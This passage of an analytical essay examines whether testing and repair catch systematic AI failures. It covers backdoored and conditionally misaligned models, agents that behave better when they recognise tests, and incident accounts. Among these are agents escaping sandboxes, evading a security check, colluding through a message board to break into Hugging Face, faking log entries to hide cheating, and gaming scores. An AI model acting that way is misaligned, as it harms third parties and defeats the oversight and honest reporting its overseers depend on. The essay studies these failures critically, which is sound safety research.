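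Anthropic reports that the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

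In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. About 2,400 training examples brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the agent was optimising its score on Petri, the same test used to report the result.

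These results rule out the possibility that the models merely learned to pass particular tests, but they don't show that the repairs work in every context. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks with the same failure mechanism as the ones the agents optimised for, because lying under pressure and lying on instruction may need different repairs. They also chose only failures common enough to keep the model's score at or below 90% on each benchmark, so a violation that occurs in one run out of a thousand would not have qualified. They did not check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

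Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is still misaligned. Chen and colleagues respond that they use benchmarks to decide whether a repair works, so nobody has to rely on fallible judgement. That answers the concern only if the benchmarks include the contexts where the failure might survive.

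The repairing agents also cheated, and a monitor caught them doing so in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This exploits the same weakness as testing ineffective fixes until one happens to pass. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

### What the repairs cost

The study's check for side effects required that a repaired model show no clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. In the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues write that the chosen methods preserve general capability, but the detailed results support the paper's more cautious wording, "largely preserves".

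Scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the test was too small to detect changes below about 11 to 13 points. But if the repairs had no real effect on instruction-following and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The true chance is somewhat higher because the ten repairs used only five models, so some shared the same starting scores. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

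Worse instruction-following could be a serious problem for an agent. An agent that deceives less but loses track of its instructions more often could still break some of the same rules by accident. Nobody has measured whether this happened, because the instruction tests covered things like answer format rather than limits on what an agent may do.

A repair can also make a different failure worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to give answers consistent with one another. Two of these methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, with improvement in 12% to 42% of runs. When Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. This rule doesn't protect against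 side effects outside those ten.

### Misbehaviour that survives behind a cue

Safety training can leave in place a failure tied to a trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models they called sleeper agents, and the misbehaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that cause failures and train against them. The experiment did not show whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

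Later work suggests that a fix can remove a failure from some tests without removing the failure itself. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and had then become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents' work.

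*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises both of these studies and looks for the same pattern after three common remedies for emergent misalignment. Its experiments mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. The models were asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, with and without a cue that recalled the bad training data, such as an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template.

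The first remedy diluted the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the cue and 22.3% of the time with it. Even with 5% insecure code, the model still gave some misaligned answers when the cue was present. Another experiment mixed fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient with harmless recipes for other food. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

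The second remedy, training on good examples after the damage, is closest to what a developer does after finding a failure. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned in the standard test. With the coding cue, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it, while an untouched GPT-4o gave none. The training greatly reduced the failure, even with the cue, but didn't fully remove it. A tester who knew the cue would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

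The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is used during the original training. The developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user asked for, so the model has less reason to learn it as a general habit. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a formatting cue was present. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most models. But when the researchers repeated the inoculating instruction after training, telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some models, the persona also came back when the instruction was never to adopt unexpected characters, which a tester looking for this failure would be unlikely to try.

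Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model learns two things from the bad training data: a change in its general tendencies and a change tied to features of the data, such as code. Training on ordinary conversations pushes towards reversing the general change, but it does little to the change tied to code because those conversations contain none. Training lowers the elicitation probability p(x) for the inputs x it samples, and how far the improvement spreads to other inputs depends on luck and generalisation.

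These results may overstate the problem. The experiments used small amounts of supervised training on artificial data, while MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic setting. Two normal features of reinforcement learning also reduced misalignment. Training on the model's own responses cut the misalignment triggered by one cue from 21.6% to 11.6%, and including written reasoning in the training data cut it in another model from 18.4% to 3.1%. Emergent misalignment may also be less general than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, though it also replicated in GPT-4o.

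However, ordinary training has produced at least one failure of this sort that nobody planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The cause was contaminated data from an automated process. Standard safety tests missed the problem because they present harmful requests on their own, whereas real users often add formatting instructions.

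Unlike an outside tester, a developer has access to the training data. If the failure came from insecure code, the developer can put code into the tests. Developers can also sometimes interfere with the cause directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes removing a small set of directions from a model's internal activity at every step of the harmful training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero across 83 groups of test questions. This comes closer than the other methods to correcting a faulty line of code, but it prevented a failure instead of repairing one, and the researchers had to know which training was harmful. They also acknowledge that a general improvement in alignment would have produced the same results.

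### Fewer violations or better-hidden ones

Training can also teach a model to behave well when it recognises a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models they had trained to take fewer covert actions also became more aware of being tested. The fall in covert actions may have been largely real, but the rise in awareness makes its size uncertain.

Suppose again that a model breaks a rule in 20% of the runs it believes are real, and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, testers see violations in 10% of runs. If that rate falls to 1% after training, the training may have fixed the failure almost completely, partly, or not at all.

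| Share of tests recognised after training | Violation rate in runs the model takes for real |
|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% (no repair) |

A developer therefore has to measure the model's awareness of being tested before and after the repair. In the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that increased this awareness. This is a sensible precaution, but it can miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

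Another approach is to stop the model from using information that distinguishes tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that this would neutralise any trigger that works by signalling real use, without anyone having to guess what the trigger is. In experiments on several models, removing simple clues was enough in some cases, but in others the behaviour came back under stronger pressure. The method also doesn't address cues that can occur in both tests and real use, such as a Python template.

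### Repairs under further training

Developers often continue to train a model after repairing it, to improve its reasoning or adapt it to a customer's work. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether repairs survive this further training. They trained an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then repaired it in several ways and trained it again, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems or on examples of the cheating itself. The figures are the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the hint but incorrectly with it, choosing the answer the hint pointed to.

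| Method of repair | Right after the repair | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Earlier work had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model may behave as badly as before once it gets past them. Under GRPO, a partly repaired model rarely starts to cheat, so it gets little practice at stopping. PEARL, the researchers' own method, starts some training attempts partway through an old cheating response, as a tester might restart an agent in the middle of a run, and rewards the model for recovering.

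After repair with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, unrelated training roughly doubled the model's cheating rate, to 11% and 12%. The model may have been drifting back towards its ordinary behaviour and not towards the planted habit, because both rates are still well below the 26.1% at which it followed such hints before anyone taught it to cheat. About 2,000 training examples, most of them cheating, had originally raised the rate to 70.3%. The last column shows that a similar number raised the repaired models' rate only about half as far. If the training settings were comparable, the repairs also made the habit harder to learn again.

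He and colleagues also repaired a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, and PEARL reduced them to 1.0%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8% with supervised fine-tuning and under 2% with PEARL. Unrelated training made hardly any difference this time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that models kept about the same level of misalignment throughout further harmless training. Later training can therefore weaken a repair, but it doesn't always, and the choice of repair method matters.

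On a smaller model whose cheating had a known trigger, however, plain supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against a large number of cheating examples. Knowing the trigger lets a developer target the repair. In all of these experiments, the researchers had that knowledge or something close to it, because they had planted the failures and tested for them with the same kinds of hint.

### OpenAI's long-running model

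The fullest public account of a developer finding and fixing failures in a real agent is OpenAI's, published on 20 July 2026. The agent was an internal general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored what it did.

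The model soon behaved in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not revealed. In one case, it was trying to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task based on a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed the competition's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. To do so, it had to get out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and it spent an hour finding a way. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security check that was blocking it.

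OpenAI withdrew access to the model and made four changes. It turned the incidents into new adversarial evaluations and trained the model further, including on remembering instructions during long runs. It added a monitor that reads a run's steps together, because steps that are acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

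OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. However, they caused unnecessary interruptions, which OpenAI was still trying to reduce.

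Much of this supports the optimists. The failures recurred, people noticed them during a restricted release, and OpenAI could turn them into tests. It found that improvement on those tests went along with safer behaviour in real use, as a developer would hope if the tests covered the right contexts. But the evaluations before release had missed the failures and one result was already public, so the optimists' argument can depend heavily on late discovery.

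It is much less clear that OpenAI removed the cause. The replay tested the monitor, which blocks the effects of misaligned actions. Testing whether retraining made the model less inclined to break rules would require comparing how often it tried before and after, and OpenAI gave no figures for this. A small replay could not have settled the question because, as OpenAI noted, the model might not repeat the same misaligned action even if nothing had been fixed.

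Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objected that the safeguards work mainly by catching attempts, "not by removing the motivation to try". He had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted misaligned actions. He also doubted that forgetfulness was the real problem. Forgetting could explain why the model followed the wrong one of two instructions about where to post its results, but not why it treated the sandbox as an obstacle to overcome, which better memory alone would probably not change.

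Mowshowitz's larger worry is that developers will use each incident to patch one more symptom while more capable models find new ways around the safeguards. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, provided the underlying model is plausibly aligned. OpenAI holds that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so monitoring and the ability to pause are necessary in any case. The two views are compatible for this model's next few months, but they differ on whether repeated patching eventually fixes the cause.

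How well a monitor protects against a persistent agent depends on what happens after it catches something. Suppose it has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. If the agent can try again after being caught, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the first alarm ends the session, the chance is 5%, however many times the agent would have tried. OpenAI's monitor falls between the two, because it pauses the session and lets the user decide whether the alarm was false and the work should continue.

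## Where were the real failures of 2025 and 2026 first noticed?

In most of the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, testers were not the first to notice the failure. We would expect them to be first if tests usually exposed systematic failures before they did harm.

| Failure | Who noticed it first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025 | Users, though some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before release | About three days from the start of the rollout |
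| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen warning signs since May | Two days for Hugging Face to cut the agents off, nine for OpenAI to connect them to the intrusion |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations, April to July 2026 | Anthropic, when it searched its old records | About three months for the earliest |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authorised scope, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | Before release |

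### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was a chat model and not an agent, but its failure was clearly systematic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for responses like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

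OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The results of those tests looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

More test runs would not have helped, because OpenAI's user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well in a trial that measures it.

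After the release, events went much as the optimists would expect. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in user feedback and its own monitoring. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The repair was unusually easy because OpenAI still had a better version to go back to, an option a developer lacks when all its earlier versions share the fault.

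OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### Two months of warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. In each task of the test, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its agents' full ability, but it had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

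The agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an internal software-download service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

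The failure had been recurring for two months. The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training gets a task that it can't do without the internet, and tries to break through the restriction |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access |
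| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run needn't stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the software service; staff discover that agents have taken control of it, and close the routes they used |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and set up a new message board |
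| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds the connection |

The first three premises of the optimists' argument held up fairly well here. The failure recurred, OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected it more than once, and responders traced the June alert to the right evaluation. But nobody drew the right conclusion in time. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance in early July, and that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

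The early July fix blocked particular routes but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Agents were back on the internet within two days. Mowshowitz later criticised the same weakness in OpenAI's handling of its long-running model.

OpenAI also needed outside help to discover what its agents had done. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

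### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the intrusion, OpenAI used newer methods to search the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. In training runs that had contributed to the research model, cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common. Training had rewarded some of these attempts, which reinforced the behavior. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead and got full marks.

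The contexts were also easy to describe. OpenAI's tests included 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

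This is good evidence that the failure had a stable cause and that OpenAI could have found it in its own records before July. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have found it, because OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its search. Hindsight also weakens its claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. An alert alone wouldn't have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI therefore now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

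OpenAI also removed the software service from the test environment, restricted network access, and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluations. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It plans to penalise this kind of behaviour more consistently during training, which is the only one of these measures aimed at the cause.

### Misbehaviour by agents that knew they were in a test

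The evaluation itself gave the agents a reason to commit these violations. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. Other evaluations might hide such violations, because agents may behave better when they recognise a test.

In the transcripts METR checked for its investigation, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of it. One agent reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server", and not Hugging Face's systems. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. These findings contradict an earlier report in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have considered their work to be cheating.

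The agents also tried to hide their cheating. They believed the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the secret code improperly, but no such check existed. At least 20% of those METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries, though METR saw only small trials. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, so their concealment did not stop the people who eventually looked from finding the cheating. An agent that expected people to read its reasoning might have been harder to catch.

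The test conditions also made the failure much more frequent than it would be in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product could cut their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of what it had been. In the earlier notation, q(x) was far above p(x), whereas the usual worry is that it is far below. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.05%, for example, a tester would need about 6,000 runs instead of 59 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A bare test environment can therefore reveal violations very well, provided someone is watching and the agents can't reach real systems.

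### Anthropic's models and the real internet

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had been responsible for the intrusion. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that helped run the tests.

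The failures had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and Anthropic found all of them within about a day of starting to look. The two affected organisations that it reached had not noticed anything either. The failures occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so a person who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. An automated search for internet access was far more effective. AISI discovered its own live-internet incident sooner, within three days.

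Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. They responded differently from one another as the evidence against this mounted.

Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and when the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real site. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real but never stopped for that reason, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

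Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing it would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

An internal research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. It later worked out that the system was real and stopped the attack on its own. Anthropic notes that this was the newest of the three models, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

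Here, the models behaved worse because they believed they were in a test, and the test consisted of attacking things. A model that mistakes the real world for such a test may do serious harm while trying to do what it was asked.

That makes most of what happened closer to a slip than a violation. Anthropic similarly considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Opus 4.7's decision to carry on is harder to excuse, although its instructions set no limits on where it could look for the answer. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

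The stable cause was therefore partly in the models and partly in the test environment, and the environment was easier to fix. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review. It planned to monitor evaluation records more closely and to check the companies that run its tests more strictly. It also thought that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the breaches. An entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), adds that Anthropic also paused some training and made organisational changes.

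### When many copies fail together

A failure is easier to notice when many copies of a model share it. Reports of GPT-4o's flattery were widespread within days, and OpenAI's agents drew attention in early July by overloading a service. Nothing comparable drew attention to Anthropic's six runs.

But a shared failure can also do more harm before anyone responds. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a three-day failure could reach many of them. At Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling one process to having extensive control of several groups of machines. They did this partly by passing stolen credentials and working methods to one another, so each agent could build on what the others had achieved.

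Cooperation also undermines the usual calculations about test runs, which treat each run as independent. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would think of setting up a message board. A test of 100 isolated agents has about a 1% chance of including one, while a launch of 20,000 agents has an 86% chance. Once the board exists, it becomes part of the context for every agent that finds it, which changes p(x) for all of them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as already established on the board quickly joined the attack. Presumably most of them would never have attacked Hugging Face alone, so a test of single agents would have given a very misleading estimate.

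Withdrawing a faulty model also can't take back information that an agent has already seen, such as the non-public Medicare files that an OpenAI agent opened in Australia.

### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of testing that caught a failure before release. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters, citing the WSJ, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

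This is what the optimists' argument predicts. The failure was frequent enough to appear in tests, the tests included contexts that triggered it, and the model did not hide it well enough to pass. The company also acted on the result, though it had not acted on the testers' doubts about GPT-4o or the alert of 27 June.

However, OpenAI had just learned what to look for from the Hugging Face intrusion, after which it wrote a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. Like a programmer's regression test, a test that developers write after an incident can catch the next occurrence of the same failure, but it is less likely to catch one that nobody has seen yet. Holding a model back protects the public but does not remove the cause of the failure.

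### Which failures become public

These cases don't establish that tests miss three out of four systematic failures, because developers seldom report failures they fixed before release, and nobody can report failures that went unnoticed. Two invented histories, each with 100 systematic failures, show how little readers can learn from the public record.

| | Tests catch most failures | Tests catch few failures |
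|---|---|---|
| Failures caught before release | 90 | 10 |
| Of these, made public | 2 | 2 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 90 |
| Of these, noticed later and made public | 6 | 6 |

Someone who reads only the published cases sees two successes and six misses in both histories, even though the tests are nine times as effective in the first.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the number of unnoticed failures isn't negligible. Its six runs would probably have stayed unknown for longer if OpenAI had not published its own incident, and a developer that has never searched its records has nothing to report. However, calculator hacking shows that testing might have caught some failures that were first noticed in real use.

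The published accounts are also incomplete. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions that METR would investigate, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. It did not examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a full investigation should answer both questions, which might take weeks or months. For now, the evidence about causes and repairs comes almost entirely from the developers.

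The record is least useful for comparing systematic failures with random ones. If an agent garbles a command and loses an hour's work, the user will probably just run it again and no newspaper will report it, but newspapers will report an attack by hundreds of agents on the same company. The well-known cases are therefore nearly all systematic, and would be even if random failures did more damage in total. For a fair comparison, investigators would need to take a random sample of all runs, count both kinds of failure, and record whether anyone had noticed each one at the time.
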